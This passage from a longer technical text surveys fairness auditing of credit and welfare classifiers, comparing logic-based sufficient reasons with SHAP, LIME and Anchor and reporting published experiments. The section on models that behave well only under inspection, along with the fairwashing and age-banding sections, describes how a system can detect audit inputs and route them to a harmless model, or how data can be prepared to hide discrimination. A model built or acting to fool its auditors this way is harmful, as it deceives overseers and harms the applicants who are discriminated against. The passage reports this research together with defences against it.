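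April's reasons show no sign of this bias, although the college would make a biased decision about 12 of the 32 possible kinds of applicant. A single explanation that doesn't mention the hometown therefore doesn't show that a model is unbiased. A college that gives only one reason per decision could also leave the hometown out of Robin's explanation, but not out of Scott's.

### Checking for bias without listing the reasons

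Some decisions have too many sufficient reasons to list. Darwiche and Hirth therefore use the complete reason, a single formula that joins all the sufficient reasons with "or". Scott's simplifies to

R and [(E and (G or W or not F)) or (G and W)],

and Robin's to

[E and F and (G or W)] or [R and ((E and G) or (E and W) or (G and W))].

The test for bias in a decision replaces every unprotected fact in its formula with "true". Scott's formula shrinks to R, so the admission still depends on the hometown. Robin's formula becomes true whatever R is, so the hometown doesn't affect that admission. The test for bias in the classifier sets R to true and then to false in Robin's formula, leaving the other facts open. The two results differ, so the classifier is biased.

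A program can build the complete reason directly if it has the classifier as a suitable circuit. Every "or" in the circuit must be a choice on one feature, with one branch for applicants who have it and another for those who lack it, and the parts joined by an "and" must have no features in common. The program then makes two changes:

1. It adds a third branch to every choice, for applicants who meet the remaining conditions of both existing branches. Among applicants who passed the exam, the college admits first-time applicants with good grades or work experience, and repeat applicants from rich hometowns. The new branch covers people from rich hometowns with good grades or work experience, who get in either way.
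2. It deletes every condition that is false of the applicant. For Robin, the branch for repeat applicants disappears.

Without the first change, the second would remove the hometown from Robin's circuit, and with it the evidence against the classifier.

Each change takes one pass through the circuit, and so does the test for a biased decision, so the time depends on the size of the circuit and not on the number of reasons. Under the previous section's rule that any 10 of 20 conditions are enough, one approval can have 184,756 reasons. The rule still fits into a diagram with 110 decision points, because the diagram only has to track how many conditions have been met and how many have failed.

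Getting the circuit is the harder part. Programs can compile some Bayesian networks and neural networks into this form, but Darwiche (2020), in *Three Modern Roles for Logic in AI*, promises efficient answers only if the compilation succeeds. Decision trees are easier because Darwiche and Ji (2022), in *On the Computation of Necessary and Sufficient Explanations*, give a formula for reading the complete reason directly from a tree, including one with numerical features. For example, if a tree only tests whether income exceeds £20,000 or £35,000, three bands are enough to represent income.

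Darwiche and Ji also show how to get the contrastive explanations from the complete reason. One of Scott's is {R} alone, which immediately shows the bias.

### Reading bias from attributions

The post-hoc approach looks at the value an attribution method gives the protected feature. Jain, Reddy and Ghosh (2020), in *Biased Models Have Biased Explanations*, tried this on COMPAS, a program that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. They had no access to the program, so they trained a model to imitate its scores from data that included race. Race had a mean absolute SHAP value of 0.05 in the imitation, compared with 0.01 when they shuffled race among the defendants. They took this as a violation of demographic parity, which requires the model's scores to be independent of group membership. But the SHAP values are for the imitation, which had race as an input whether or not COMPAS did.

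A nonzero attribution does not show that a decision was biased. If all 32 kinds of applicant are equally likely, the exact SHAP scores for the hometown are 0.35 for Scott, 0.14 for Robin and −0.14 for April. April would conclude that coming from an ordinary town had counted against the application, but the college would have admitted April from any town. The scores correctly rank Scott first, but they provide no threshold for separating biased decisions from unbiased ones.

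A score of zero for a protected feature does not rule out discrimination either. The honours student in the previous section had a score of zero for the only fact that mattered. Even when the score is right and the model ignores the protected feature, outcomes can still differ between groups.

Mougan, State and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Demographic Parity*, show when the inference is valid. For a linear model whose features are statistically independent, the protected feature's Shapley values are all zero exactly when demographic parity holds. This no longer holds when features are dependent, as *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) also notes. In their counterexample, a score takes the values −2, −1, 1 and 2 equally often, and people with a score of −1 or 1 belong to one group and the rest to the other. Group membership gets a Shapley value of zero for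 everyone, but a bank that lends to people who score above 1.5 would lend to half of one group and nobody in the other.

Begley, Schwedes and colleagues found much the same with real data in *Explainability for fair machine learning* (2020). They trained a model to predict from census records who earns more than $50,000, then retrained it with a penalty on the influence of sex, a technique that could also be used to hide bias deliberately. The new model's output did not depend on sex, but it made the same prediction as the old one for more than 98% of people, and the gap between men and women fell only from 0.193 to 0.184. The new model was instead using marital status and family relationship as proxies for sex.

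Training a model to reduce an attribution can work better if the attribution comes from a separate model. Hickey, Di Stefano and Vasileiou (2020), in *Fairness by Explicability and Adversarial SHAP Learning*, imagine an outside auditor who fits a straight line that predicts the model's scores from group membership alone. They penalise the model for the SHAP values of group membership in that line. The line's slope is the difference between the groups' average scores, so the penalty acts on that difference, including any part that comes from proxies.

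On artificial data, a strong penalty cut the slope from 0.404 to 0.142 and reduced accuracy by about four percentage points. On commercial credit data, with age as the protected feature, an equally strong penalty removed the gap in favourable decisions, but only by pushing every score above the threshold, so a lender could hardly use the model. The result also depends on the choice of auditor, and Hickey and colleagues warn that fairness in their sense does not guarantee equal outcomes. An auditor who also included postcodes might find no effect of group membership even though the gap remained.

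### Proxies

The sufficient-reason test cannot detect proxies either. A sufficient reason can contain only features that the model uses, so a model that never receives an applicant's race passes, however it uses postcodes. The test would also find no biased decision in the retrained model of Begley and colleagues, despite the gap of 0.184.

One remedy is to protect the proxies as well. Darwiche and Hirth give zip codes as an example of a protected feature. But someone has to decide which proxies to protect. Cooper and Bousdira (2026), in *Fairness of Classifiers in the Presence of Constraints between Features*, point out that protecting every feature logically linked to a protected one goes too far. Only people with jobs can be on maternity leave, so this policy would make employment a protected feature.

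Cooper and Bousdira suggest using a causal graph, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, and protecting every feature that the original protected features affect. This would protect maternity leave, which is affected by sex. In any realistic graph it would also protect income, and a bank that may not consider income can hardly lend responsibly. Other researchers exempt variables whose dependence on a protected feature is acceptable. Cooper and Bousdira leave that judgment to experts in each field, which is sensible but means that the logic cannot settle the most contested cases.

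Sonna and Grastien (2025), in *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions*, rely instead on background knowledge, which is a set of constraints that all real people satisfy. They count an explanation as proxy discrimination if it omits the protected feature but covers only people who share the same value of that feature. In their example, a model rates a man called Yahya a good credit risk, and the explanation includes being single and borrowing to buy a car. Under these constraints, no woman is both single and borrowing to buy a car, so the explanation applies only to men.

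They still conclude that the model treated Yahya fairly, because a matching explanation gives the same result for women who are not single and whose age, savings and loan duration fall in the same coarse categories of the model. This conclusion assumes that these women are the right counterparts of single men, which no solver can check.

The constraint is doubtful. Sonna and Grastien took it from the German credit data, which codes sex and marital status unreliably. Hawa, an applicant in their appendix, is a single woman borrowing for a car. If such women exist, Yahya's explanation does not apply only to men.

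Such constraints also catch only perfect proxies. If 95% of the people in a postcode belong to one ethnic group, an explanation that cites the postcode also covers the other 5%, so it passes.

### Applicants who cannot exist

The test compares the applicant with someone who differs only in protected features, but sometimes no such person could exist. The model's output for this impossible applicant then determines whether the decision counts as biased, even though that output never affects anyone. Sonna and Grastien prove that whenever a perfect proxy exists, there are two decision procedures that treat all real people identically, even though only one is biased by Darwiche and Hirth's definition.

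Ignoring the constraints between features can make a fair decision look unfair. In an example from Cooper and Bousdira, a free training course is open to people who are neither employed nor on maternity leave. Everyone on maternity leave has a job, so "not employed" is a sufficient reason for accepting someone. If that constraint is ignored, the only sufficient reason seems to be "not employed" together with "not on maternity leave", so the decision appears to depend on a protected feature.

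It can also make an unfair decision look fair. Suppose an adoption agency asks whether each of two prospective parents is of the same race as the child, and whether the parents are of the same race as each other. The example treats matching the child's race as legitimate, but treats whether the parents match each other as a protected feature. The agency approves a couple if both parents match the child, or if neither does and they match each other. When all three people are of the same race, "both parents match the child" is a sufficient reason for approval and includes no protected feature. But two parents who match the child must also match each other, so the agency approves every same-race couple and refuses every mixed-race one.

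Cooper and Bousdira deal with this by considering only possible cases and discarding a reason if another covers all the same cases and more. "The parents are of the same race" covers more cases than "both parents match the child", so it is the only reason left, and it is unfair. *Sufficient reasons for classifier decisions in the presence of constraints* (2021) had already used constraints to remove redundant facts from explanations, such as a prerequisite for a course already mentioned. *Fairness Invariants* (2026) instead changes the question by altering the protected features together with anything that logically depends on them, so turning a woman on maternity leave into a man would also end the leave.

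For a whole classifier, Cooper and Bousdira compare three standards, from the weakest to the strictest:

- Changing only protected features never changes a decision.
- Every decision has at least one fair reason.
- Every decision has only fair reasons.

The three standards are equivalent if no constraint links protected features to unprotected ones, but otherwise the choice between them matters. If the agency approved only couples in which both parents match the child, every decision would have a fair reason, but no mixed-race couple could adopt. Only the strictest standard rules out this policy, and it would accept a policy of approving couples in which at least one parent matches. A solver can check the weakest standard in a single call. The best known complexity bounds for the other two are much higher, and Cooper and Bousdira concede that this makes them difficult to apply.

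### Differences between groups

Unbiased decisions can add up to very unequal outcomes. A bank that looks only at income, for example, may refuse most women. Biased decisions can also produce equal approval rates. Suppose a bank approves only men with a steady income and women without one. If half of each sex has a steady income, men and women get loans at the same rate, even though changing any applicant's sex would reverse the decision.

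*Shapley meets Rawls* (Amri-Jouidel, Kemel and Mussard, 2026) describes three common criteria for comparing groups: equal rates of favourable decisions, equal error rates, and predictions that are equally reliable for each group. A classifier cannot generally meet all three. The well-known complaint against COMPAS, that it produced more false alarms for ethnic minorities, concerns error rates. A defendant's sufficient reasons could not have revealed this disparity, because detecting it requires records of who went on to reoffend.

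Attribution is more useful here if it explains the gap between groups. Begley and colleagues changed the value function in Shapley's formula so that the features' scores add up to the difference between the groups' average predictions. Their retraining moved part of this total from sex to marital status, but retraining cannot lower the total without narrowing the gap. Amri-Jouidel and colleagues first divide the outcome between the groups and then divide each group's share among the features. By most of their measures, age and working hours disadvantaged women in census data on incomes, while marital status disadvantaged men.

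Mougan and colleagues train a second model to predict people's group from the attributions of the other features. If it does better than chance, the original model treats the groups differently, even if their outcomes are the same. All of these methods require knowing which group each person in a sample belongs to, so a lender that does not record race would have to find that out first.

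## Tests of explanations against the models they explain

The college and loan examples show that attribution scores can mislead, but not how often they do for models trained on real data. Some researchers have measured this by generating post-hoc explanations for an ordinary model and checking each one against the model. Others have deliberately built models that discriminate, to see whether the explanations reveal it.

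### Checking explanations with a solver

Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2019), in *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations*, carried out an early audit of this kind on boosted trees. For each of five data sets, they took three steps:

1. They trained a model on 80% of the cases and translated it into logical formulas.
2. They ran LIME and Anchor on every distinct case and noted which facts each explanation cited.
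3. They had a solver search for a counterexample, which is another possible case that shares those facts but gets a different decision.

Anchor, a 2018 method from the developers of LIME, outputs a short if-then rule instead of scores, such as "if the applicant has a guarantor, then approve". It tests candidate rules on randomly altered versions of the applicant and looks for one under which the model almost always makes the same decision, say 95% of the time. Because the rule comes from sampling, it isn't proven to be a sufficient reason for the decision, though it reads like one.

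The paper illustrates the audit with a toy model that sorts animals into classes. The model classes a pit viper as a reptile, and Anchor explains this with the rule that an animal recorded as having no hair, milk, teeth or fins is a reptile. A toad in the data set is a counterexample, because it has the same four entries but the model classes it as an amphibian. The model never uses the entries for hair and teeth. The solver's explanation for the viper has six conditions (no feathers, no milk, no fins, no legs, a backbone and a tail), and the model classes every possible animal that meets them as a reptile.

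Ignatiev and colleagues call an explanation *optimistic* if the facts it cites do not guarantee the decision, in which case the solver finds a counterexample. An explanation is *pessimistic* if its facts guarantee the decision but some of them are unnecessary. It is *realistic* if its facts are a sufficient reason. The table gives the percentage of each kind.

| Data set | LIME: optimistic | LIME: pessimistic | LIME: realistic | Anchor: optimistic | Anchor: pessimistic | Anchor: realistic |
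|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (census incomes) | 61.3 | 7.9 | 30.8 | 80.5 | 1.6 | 17.9 |
| Lending (online loans) | 24.0 | 0.4 | 75.6 | 3.0 | 0.0 | 97.0 |
| Recidivism (released prisoners) | 94.1 | 4.6 | 1.3 | 99.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| COMPAS (defendants) | 71.9 | 20.6 | 7.5 | 84.4 | 1.7 | 13.9 |
| German credit | 85.3 | 14.6 | 0.1 | 99.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

More than 99% of Anchor's explanations were optimistic on the recidivism and German credit data, but only 3% were on the lending data. The number of features that the model's decisions depended on probably explains much of this difference. On the lending data, the shortest sufficient reasons averaged 1.4 features, and Anchor's rules averaged 1.3. On the German data, the shortest sufficient reasons averaged 6.3 features, but Anchor's rules averaged only 2.2.

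However, a single counterexample makes an explanation optimistic. A rule that holds for 95% of possible applicants gets the same label as one that holds for 55%, although Anchor is designed to find only the first kind. The audit did not measure how common the counterexamples were, so the 99% does not mean that Anchor's rules would usually be wrong about the next applicant.

### Scores are not reasons

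The result for LIME must be interpreted even more carefully, because feature attribution was never designed to pass a test of sufficiency. LIME outputs scores, which an auditor has to turn into a set of facts before a solver can check the explanation. Ignatiev and colleagues set the length of each LIME explanation to the number of features in the solver's own reason for the same case.

Suppose a bank approves anyone who meets at least 10 of 20 equally important conditions, and an applicant meets all 20. An accurate attribution gives every condition the same score, and the scores stay equally accurate however many conditions the bank shows the applicant. If it shows five, the explanation is optimistic, because meeting only those five doesn't guarantee approval. If it shows all 20, the explanation is pessimistic, because 10 are enough. If it shows 10, the explanation is realistic.

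The audit shows that a reader who takes LIME's top few features to be *the reason* for a decision will usually be wrong. It doesn't show that LIME misjudged the influence of any feature. The result still matters for refusal letters, because most applicants would read a list of the main factors as the reason they were refused.

### Which applicants count as possible

The solver's counterexamples may also describe people who cannot exist, such as an unmarried husband. Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues (2022), in *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True*, repeated the audit with such cases ruled out.

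One example is a small model that predicts a high income for anyone who is married. Among people who are not married, it predicts a low income for men who are not husbands and a high income for everyone else. Suppose it predicts a low income for a separated man, and the explanation given is that he is a man who does not live in a family. A solver can produce a counterexample, a married man who does not live in a family, for whom the model predicts a high income. The explanation is optimistic if such men exist and correct if they don't. Which one it is depends on who the auditor thinks might apply.

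Yu and colleagues wrote a program that extracts if-then rules with no exceptions in the training data, such as "every husband is married". It found about 2,000 rules per data set. The solver ignored any counterexample that broke a rule. They tested 62 versions of 24 public data sets with three types of model. The table gives the average percentage of correct explanations before and after they added the rules.

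| Method | Decision lists | Boosted trees | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 6 → 31 | 38 → 61 | 8 → 48 |
| SHAP | 49 → 92 | 73 → 94 | 59 → 95 |
| Anchor | 24 → 74 | 14 → 73 | 7 → 70 |

For most data sets, the share of correct explanations rose to over 80% for SHAP, 60% for Anchor and 40% for LIME. Many of the failures in the first audit may therefore have depended on inputs that did not describe real people.

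These figures also make the explanations look better by counting as "correct" those with unnecessary facts, which the 2019 audit called pessimistic. For LIME and SHAP, Yu and colleagues included every feature whose score favoured the decision. This can produce a long list, which is more likely to guarantee the decision than a short one. They found that most of the correct explanations were much longer than necessary. This may partly explain SHAP's lead over Anchor, which chooses its own short rules.

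The extracted rules are also sometimes wrong. They were about 99% accurate on average on data that the program had not seen, but with 2,000 rules, a real person could easily break at least one, and the audit would then treat that person as impossible. People in unusual circumstances, such as the single woman borrowing for a car in the previous section, are the most likely to break a rule, and an auditor looking for discrimination has good reason to include them. Yu and colleagues partly address this with a procedure that lists the rules behind each explanation, so that someone can reject the doubtful ones.

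Background knowledge also affects advice about what to change. Ruling out impossible combinations of features shortens sufficient reasons, but it can lengthen contrastive explanations. For decision lists on the Adult data, the shortest sufficient reasons shrank from 7.5 features to 3.7 on average, while the shortest contrastive explanations grew from 1.0 to 1.6. In the income example, marriage alone would reverse the prediction for the separated man if every combination were possible, but if no married man lives outside a family, his household would have to change as well.

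The solver was often faster than the methods it was used to check. On decision lists, it took 2 milliseconds to find a sufficient reason, compared with about 4 seconds for LIME and Anchor and 43 seconds for SHAP. On boosted trees, SHAP was the fastest, at 6 milliseconds compared with 80 for the solver. A bank that can use the solver to check explanations of its model could give applicants the solver's explanations instead.

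### Inputs that the model cannot use

A more direct test, which avoids the question of sufficiency, is to check whether an explanation calls part of the input relevant when it has no connection to the output. A faithful explanation should not. Kar, Lorini and Masquelier (2026), in *Binary Spiking Neural Networks as Causal Models*, ran this test on networks that recognise handwritten digits. Training had left some pixels disconnected from the rest of the network.

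A pixel counted as relevant if its SHAP score was far enough from zero. When SHAP used 10,000 samples, 57% of the pixels it marked as relevant had no connection to the network. The share fell to 46% with 100,000 samples and 37% with a million, while the average computation time rose from 5 seconds to almost 3 minutes. Exact SHAP scores for these pixels would be zero, and larger samples reduced their share, so at least part of the problem is probably estimation error.

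The percentages depend on the cut-off for relevance, and the 20 features of a credit model are much easier to sample than the 784 pixels of an image. Kar and colleagues prove that the solver's explanations never include a disconnected pixel. But these explanations were hardly readable either, averaging between 98 and 214 pixels for the simpler networks.

### How the data are written down

The person who prepares the data can also change an explanation. Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025) tested this on census data from Virginia in *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*. In one experiment, they grouped ages into bands and trained a new model on each version of the data. Age moved by as many as 20 places in the ranking of influences on some people's predictions. SHAP may still have been right, because a model trained on age bands may use age differently.

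Their other experiment is more worrying because they kept the model fixed and changed only the data they gave to SHAP. When they replaced one person's exact age with the median age of a band, age dropped from the most important feature to the fifth. SHAP was now explaining how the model would treat someone of a slightly different age.

A lender could hide age discrimination by choosing how to group ages into bands. Hwang and colleagues had a program search for the bands that made age look least important. The importance scores still added up to the model's original decision for at least 88% of people, so an auditor who checked the totals might not notice anything wrong. Race was even easier to hide in data on public health insurance, where putting White and Black people into one category brought the importance of race close to zero and the totals still matched the decision for 98% of people.

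This trick works only if the auditor accepts data that the lender has prepared. Hwang and colleagues recommend that audits also cover data preparation. An auditor who insisted on the original records could compare the two sets of scores.

### Models that behave well only under inspection

A lender could also tamper with the model itself. Many of the altered applications that LIME and SHAP send to a model look unlike any real one, such as an application from a 19-year-old with 30 years of credit history. The lender could train a second program to recognise altered applications and pass them to a harmless model, while a discriminatory model decides on the real ones.

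Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, built such systems for three data sets. The discriminatory part of each system used a single feature. For COMPAS, it predicted that every African-American defendant would reoffend and that nobody else would. It used gender for the German credit data and the white share of the population for data on crime in American communities. The harmless part also used a single feature, which was either random or, for the credit data, the size of the loan payments relative to income.

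The table gives the percentage of test cases in which the harmless feature replaced the protected one as the most important. It also gives the percentage of real cases in which the disguised system made the same decision as the openly discriminatory one.

| Data set | Hidden from LIME | Same decisions (LIME version) | Hidden from SHAP | Same decisions (SHAP version) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 100 | 100 | 84 | 91 |
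| Communities and Crime | 100 | 100 | 100 | 75 |
| German credit | 91 | 100 | 85 | 80 |

LIME failed almost completely. For one defendant, the coefficient for race went from −0.42 to zero, and the 0.42 was assigned to the random feature instead. Discrimination was harder to hide from SHAP. The detector misclassified some real cases as altered and sent them to the harmless model, so the disguised system discriminated less than the original. When the harmless model used two features instead of one, it displaced the protected feature in only 67% of cases in the COMPAS data and 71% in the crime data. SHAP's scores have to add up to a fixed total, which tends to spread them over several features.

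In *SHLIME*, Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues (2025) repeated the COMPAS experiment and got nearly identical results. These experiments show that the deception is possible with quite ordinary software, but they don't show how often companies do it.

A simpler audit might well have caught these systems. If an auditor changes only the race in a real defendant's record, the result still looks like a real record, so the detector should pass it to the discriminatory model, and the prediction would flip. Slack and colleagues did not try this. An exact method should not be fooled either, because every sufficient reason for such a decision contains race. But while LIME and SHAP need only the system's predictions, the exact method's solver needs formulas for the whole system, including the detector, so the company would have to hand over the system it really uses.

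### Defences

Most defences try to make the altered applications harder to recognise or to detect when the system treats them differently from real ones. *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers* (Carmichael and Scheirer, 2022) takes the second approach. An auditor collects real applications and records the system's decision on each. A program then compares the system's decision on each altered application with its decisions on the most similar real ones. Frequent disagreement suggests that the system is switching between two models.

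The method detected every attack on the three data sets without a false alarm, but the margin for LIME was tiny. One honest model got a suspicion score of 0.11 and two deceptive ones got 0.12, so an auditor would have had to know in advance to set the threshold between those scores. The margin was much wider for SHAP, where the honest models scored 0 or less and the deceptive ones at least 0.12.

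Carmichael and Scheirer also use the program to repair explanations. It discards the suspicious altered applications and generates new ones until enough remain. On COMPAS, this put race back among the most important features and made LIME about as accurate as it had been for the honest model. The auditor needs representative data of their own but may not need much, since detection hardly got worse when the program used only a tenth of the COMPAS data.

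The survey *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence* (2023) describes several other defences. Some use constraints to keep the altered cases realistic, and others generate the cases with a model of the data. Carmichael and Scheirer note that one of the constraint methods needs an expert to write the constraints by hand. Realistic cases can also make it impossible to tell which of two features the model uses, for example if race and postcode always go together in the altered applications.

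Chauhan and colleagues instead multiply each feature's LIME score by its SHAP score. On COMPAS, the combined score kept identifying race until the detector became fairly accurate, and then got worse more gradually than LIME did. They did not test it against an attack designed for the combination, a limitation they acknowledge. The product is zero whenever either score is zero, so an attacker who completely hides race from LIME also hides it from the combined score.

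### Fairwashing

A bank that can choose its own surrogate model can mislead an auditor without building a model that behaves differently when audited. In 2019, Ulrich Aïvodji and colleagues showed that readable rule lists can make an unfair model look fair. They called this fairwashing. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2026) describes it as building a proxy model that looks fair to an auditor who relies on explanations.

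Suppose 500 men and 500 women apply for a loan, and 300 of each earn more than £30,000. The bank's model approves all 300 of these men but only 250 of the women, and it refuses everybody else. The bank then publishes the surrogate rule "approve if income is over £30,000". This rule agrees with the model on 950 of the 1,000 applications, so the bank can truthfully advertise 95% agreement. The other 50 applications are all from women who earn more than £30,000 and were refused. The rule approves 60% of both men and women, whereas the model approves 60% of men and 50% of women.

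The published rule is readable, but it did not make the decisions. The same is true of the credit rules that Hakizimana and Ledezma Espino applied after their forest had made its decisions.

The auditor could expose this rule by measuring agreement separately for each group. It is 100% for men and 90% for women.

### Explanations that are worse for some groups

Explanations can also unintentionally fit one group worse than another. Suppose 90% of a bank's applicants belong to a majority group. If a surrogate agrees with the model for 98% of majority applicants but only 70% of minority applicants, the overall agreement is still about 95%. A bank that reported only the overall figure would not know that it was misinforming almost a third of its minority applicants.

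There is less evidence on how large such gaps are in practice. Popoola and Sheppard state that explanation quality is systematically lower for demographic minorities, citing Begley and colleagues. But the experiments by Begley and colleagues in the previous section concern which features account for a gap in outcomes, not explanation quality. The results of Hwang and colleagues are more relevant. When they grouped ages into bands, the importance of age changed much more for people in some bands than in others. The size of the change also differed between people the model had classified correctly and those it had misclassified.

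Popoola and Sheppard propose that applicants who are alike in every relevant respect should get the same kind of explanation, whatever their group. In their example, a model approves two applicants who differ only in their protected group, but one explanation gives more weight to debts and the other to income. The model might judge the two groups by different standards, in which case the explanations are faithful and have exposed a problem. Or the model might treat both applicants identically, and the difference comes from the explanation method. An auditor can find out by raising both applicants' debts by the same amount and running the model again.

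Popoola and Sheppard go further and argue that post-hoc methods, by their structure, cannot certify that a model reasons fairly. The deception experiments support this for methods that only sample a model's answers, since a model can give fair answers to every sampled input and discriminate on others. The claim is too strong for post-hoc methods in general, because a solver with the model's formulas can prove that changing only the protected feature never changes a decision.

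## Tests in which the correct decision rules are known

An audit of a real credit model can show whether an explanation matches the model, but rarely whether the model has learned the right rule, because nobody has written that rule down. Some researchers therefore write the conditions for a benefit themselves, generate data for thousands of fictional applicants, label each applicant by those conditions and train a model on the labelled data. They can then check whether the model makes correct decisions for the right reasons.

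Suppose a pension is for residents over 65, and every younger person in the training data happens to live abroad. A model that looks only at residence will decide every training case correctly, but it will also wrongly approve a 30-year-old resident. *Discovering the Rationale of Decisions* (Steging, Renooij and Verheij, 2021) uses "rationale" to mean the knowledge that can justify a decision, such as the rule applied. The pension model decides the training cases correctly with an unsound rationale. "You live here" would be a faithful explanation of its approvals, so the fault is in the model, and a good explanation should ideally expose it.

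### A welfare benefit with six conditions

In 1993, Trevor Bench-Capon invented a benefit for pensioners who visit their spouse in hospital. An applicant qualifies by meeting all six conditions:

1. The applicant has reached pension age, which is 60 for women and 65 for men.
2. The applicant paid contributions in at least four of the last five years.
3. The applicant is the patient's spouse.
4. The applicant is not absent from the UK.
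5. The applicant has no more than £3,000 in capital. (The published formula refuses someone with exactly £3,000, whom the wording admits.)
6. The applicant lives less than 50 miles from the hospital if the spouse is an in-patient, or at least 50 miles away if the spouse is an out-patient.

Twelve variables describe each applicant, and Bench-Capon added 52 irrelevant ones. According to Steging, Renooij and colleagues in *Arguments, Rules and Cases in Law*, he expected the sixth condition to be the hardest for a neural network because the effect of distance reverses with the type of patient. Under the first condition, a woman of 62 can get the benefit but a man of 62 with the same record cannot, so the correct rule is biased in Darwiche and Hirth's sense. In these experiments, "correct" means only that a decision follows the rules.

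Steging, Renooij and Verheij repeated the experiment with modern software and two kinds of data. In both, half of the applicants are eligible. In type A data, each ineligible applicant fails one chosen condition and has random values for the other facts, so most fail several. In type B data, each ineligible applicant fails exactly one condition.

With Type A data, a network can easily reach the right decision for the wrong reasons. If the program generates an applicant who is too young, the chance that the random facts meet the other five conditions is only about 0.7%, so a network that ignored age would still nearly always refuse the applicant. In the 1993 study, four of the six conditions were enough to classify 98.95% of cases correctly.

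Steging and colleagues tested one condition at a time by generating applicants who met the other five. The table gives the average percentage of correct decisions for networks with one hidden layer.

| Training data | Type A test | Type B test | Only age and sex matter | Only distance and patient type matter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 of type A | 99.0 | 72.4 | 52.1 | 50.1 |
| 50,000 of type A | 99.8 | 81.0 | 60.2 | 64.4 |
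| 2,400 of type B | 96.1 | 90.5 | 86.4 | 85.8 |
| 50,000 of type B | 99.6 | 98.5 | 98.5 | 97.2 |

A network that paid everyone would score 50% in the last column, so the first network had learned essentially nothing about distance. The scores for age are hardly better, since a network that refused everyone would be right 57.5% of the time.

The type A test is also a poor guide to which network has the better rationale. The network trained on 2,400 type B applicants scored lowest on this test, but it did far better on both single conditions than a network trained on 20 times as much type A data. An agency that chose by overall accuracy would have picked the network with the worse rationale.

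The networks could learn these conditions in principle. When Steging and colleagues removed the other four conditions and the irrelevant variables, networks with two or three hidden layers scored at least 98% on both single-condition tests, even with type A data. After training on type B data, Bench-Capon's original networks had learned the age condition only partly. They paid women from about age 45 and men from about 50, which kept the five-year difference between the sexes but put both ages 15 years too low.

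A similar problem occurred with real law. Under Dutch tort law, people must repair the damage from an unlawful act only if the act is imputable to them, meaning that it was their fault or they are answerable for it by law or common opinion. Steging and colleagues encoded the law with ten yes-or-no facts, which gives 1,024 possible cases. Networks trained on 500 examples scored 98% to 99% on an ordinary test. On cases where only imputability mattered, they scored 91% to 94%, but finding a duty in every case would have scored 87.5%.

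The reason is again that few cases depend on imputability alone. Of the 912 cases without a duty to repair, only 16 lack only imputability, so a network could ignore this condition and still score about 99% on a test with equal numbers of both outcomes. Steging and colleagues report that a network wrongly imposed the duty in 87.5% of the cases without imputability. An accuracy of 91% implies that this error rate was at most about 70%, but that is still a serious failure for a court.

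A program that applied the six welfare conditions directly would get every case right, but only because the same conditions produced the labels. That is not evidence that a rule-based system would decide better than a network in a real benefits office, where the rules may be vague and the records wrong. An agency also needs to know the rules to generate type B data, and if it knows all of them, it may not need a network. The single-condition tests are more widely useful because they require knowing only part of the rule. For example, a bank that knows applicants must be adults can take the records of people it approved, lower their ages to 15, and check whether the model still approves them.

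### What SHAP and LIME revealed

In *Rationale Discovery and Explainable AI*, Steging, Renooij and Verheij tested whether post-hoc methods would have exposed the unsound networks. They averaged SHAP scores over 500 applicants and checked fewer cases with LIME, whose results did not contradict the SHAP scores.

The SHAP results were a useful warning about the network with 2,400 type A applicants. Sex and patient type were missing from the 20 most influential features, and distance scored about the same as the irrelevant variables. But for the network with 50,000 type A applicants, patient type and distance ranked high and the irrelevant variables ranked low. Someone who saw only this second SHAP chart would have thought the network sound, although it was right only 64% of the time when distance and patient type decided the case.

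SHAP may not have made a mistake here. The larger network probably used distance, but in the wrong way, and a chart of influences cannot show whether a network uses a fact correctly. For example, a network could reverse the sixth condition and approve payment to the spouses of in-patients only if they live far away. If all combinations of distance and patient type were equally common, each would have the same average influence as it has under the correct rule.

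An explanation can also disagree with the rules behind the data and still describe the model correctly. *XAI-Units* (2025) warns that an imperfectly trained model may not use those rules. For example, if a network never learned the age condition in the benefit rules, SHAP may be right to give sex little influence on the network, even though this departs from the rules. *AGOP-IxG* (2026) compared attribution methods on tabular data and found that no single method was best in every setting, so a bank cannot choose a method by reputation alone.

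Sufficient reasons would expose some of these faults more clearly. The correct rules require every successful applicant to meet the age condition, so every sufficient reason for an approval must include the applicant's age. If a network approves a woman of 40 and the reason omits her age, the omission reveals a fault. But if a network approves women from the age of 45, its reasons would include age too. A reader would notice that error only on seeing that the network had approved someone of 50, the kind of case the single-condition test is designed to produce.

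Programs that learn explicit rules can miss conditions as well. Steging, Renooij and colleagues describe one that learned highly accurate rules from the welfare data, but the rules left out contributions. A reader could see what was missing, as with the rules the customer service chatbot learned. Another rule learner used an expert's arguments about the cases it got wrong. After the expert explained six of those cases, its only remaining fault was a slightly inaccurate distance.

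### Actual causes

Known rules can also correct a different weakness of post-hoc methods, which is that many of them change one fact as if all the others would stay the same. Strobel, Azeem and Leue (2026), in *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs*, describe the dependencies among a network's inputs with structural equations, the device that HERA uses for trolleys and levers. They then look for actual causes, as Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl define them. A set of facts *X* is an actual cause of a prediction if it meets three conditions:

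1. The facts in *X* are true of the applicant, and the network made the prediction.
2. There is a way to change the facts in *X* that reverses the prediction, while some other facts *W* (possibly none) stay at their actual values and the rest follow their equations.
3. No smaller part of *X* meets the first two conditions.

The set *W* is called the contingency. If no fact depends on any other, it makes no difference whether a fact is in *W*, and for yes-or-no features the actual causes are the same as the contrastive explanations.

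In the paper's loan example, a network estimates the risk of default from five facts, and the bank treats a score of 0.5 or more as high risk. Income and the guarantor depend on nothing else. The other three facts have equations:

- Expenses are normally high if income is high.
- Cashflow is normally negative if expenses are high and income is not.
- The bank normally has unsecured exposure if cashflow is negative and there is no guarantor.

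Each equation also has a background factor, which reverses the normal value for applicants who are exceptions.

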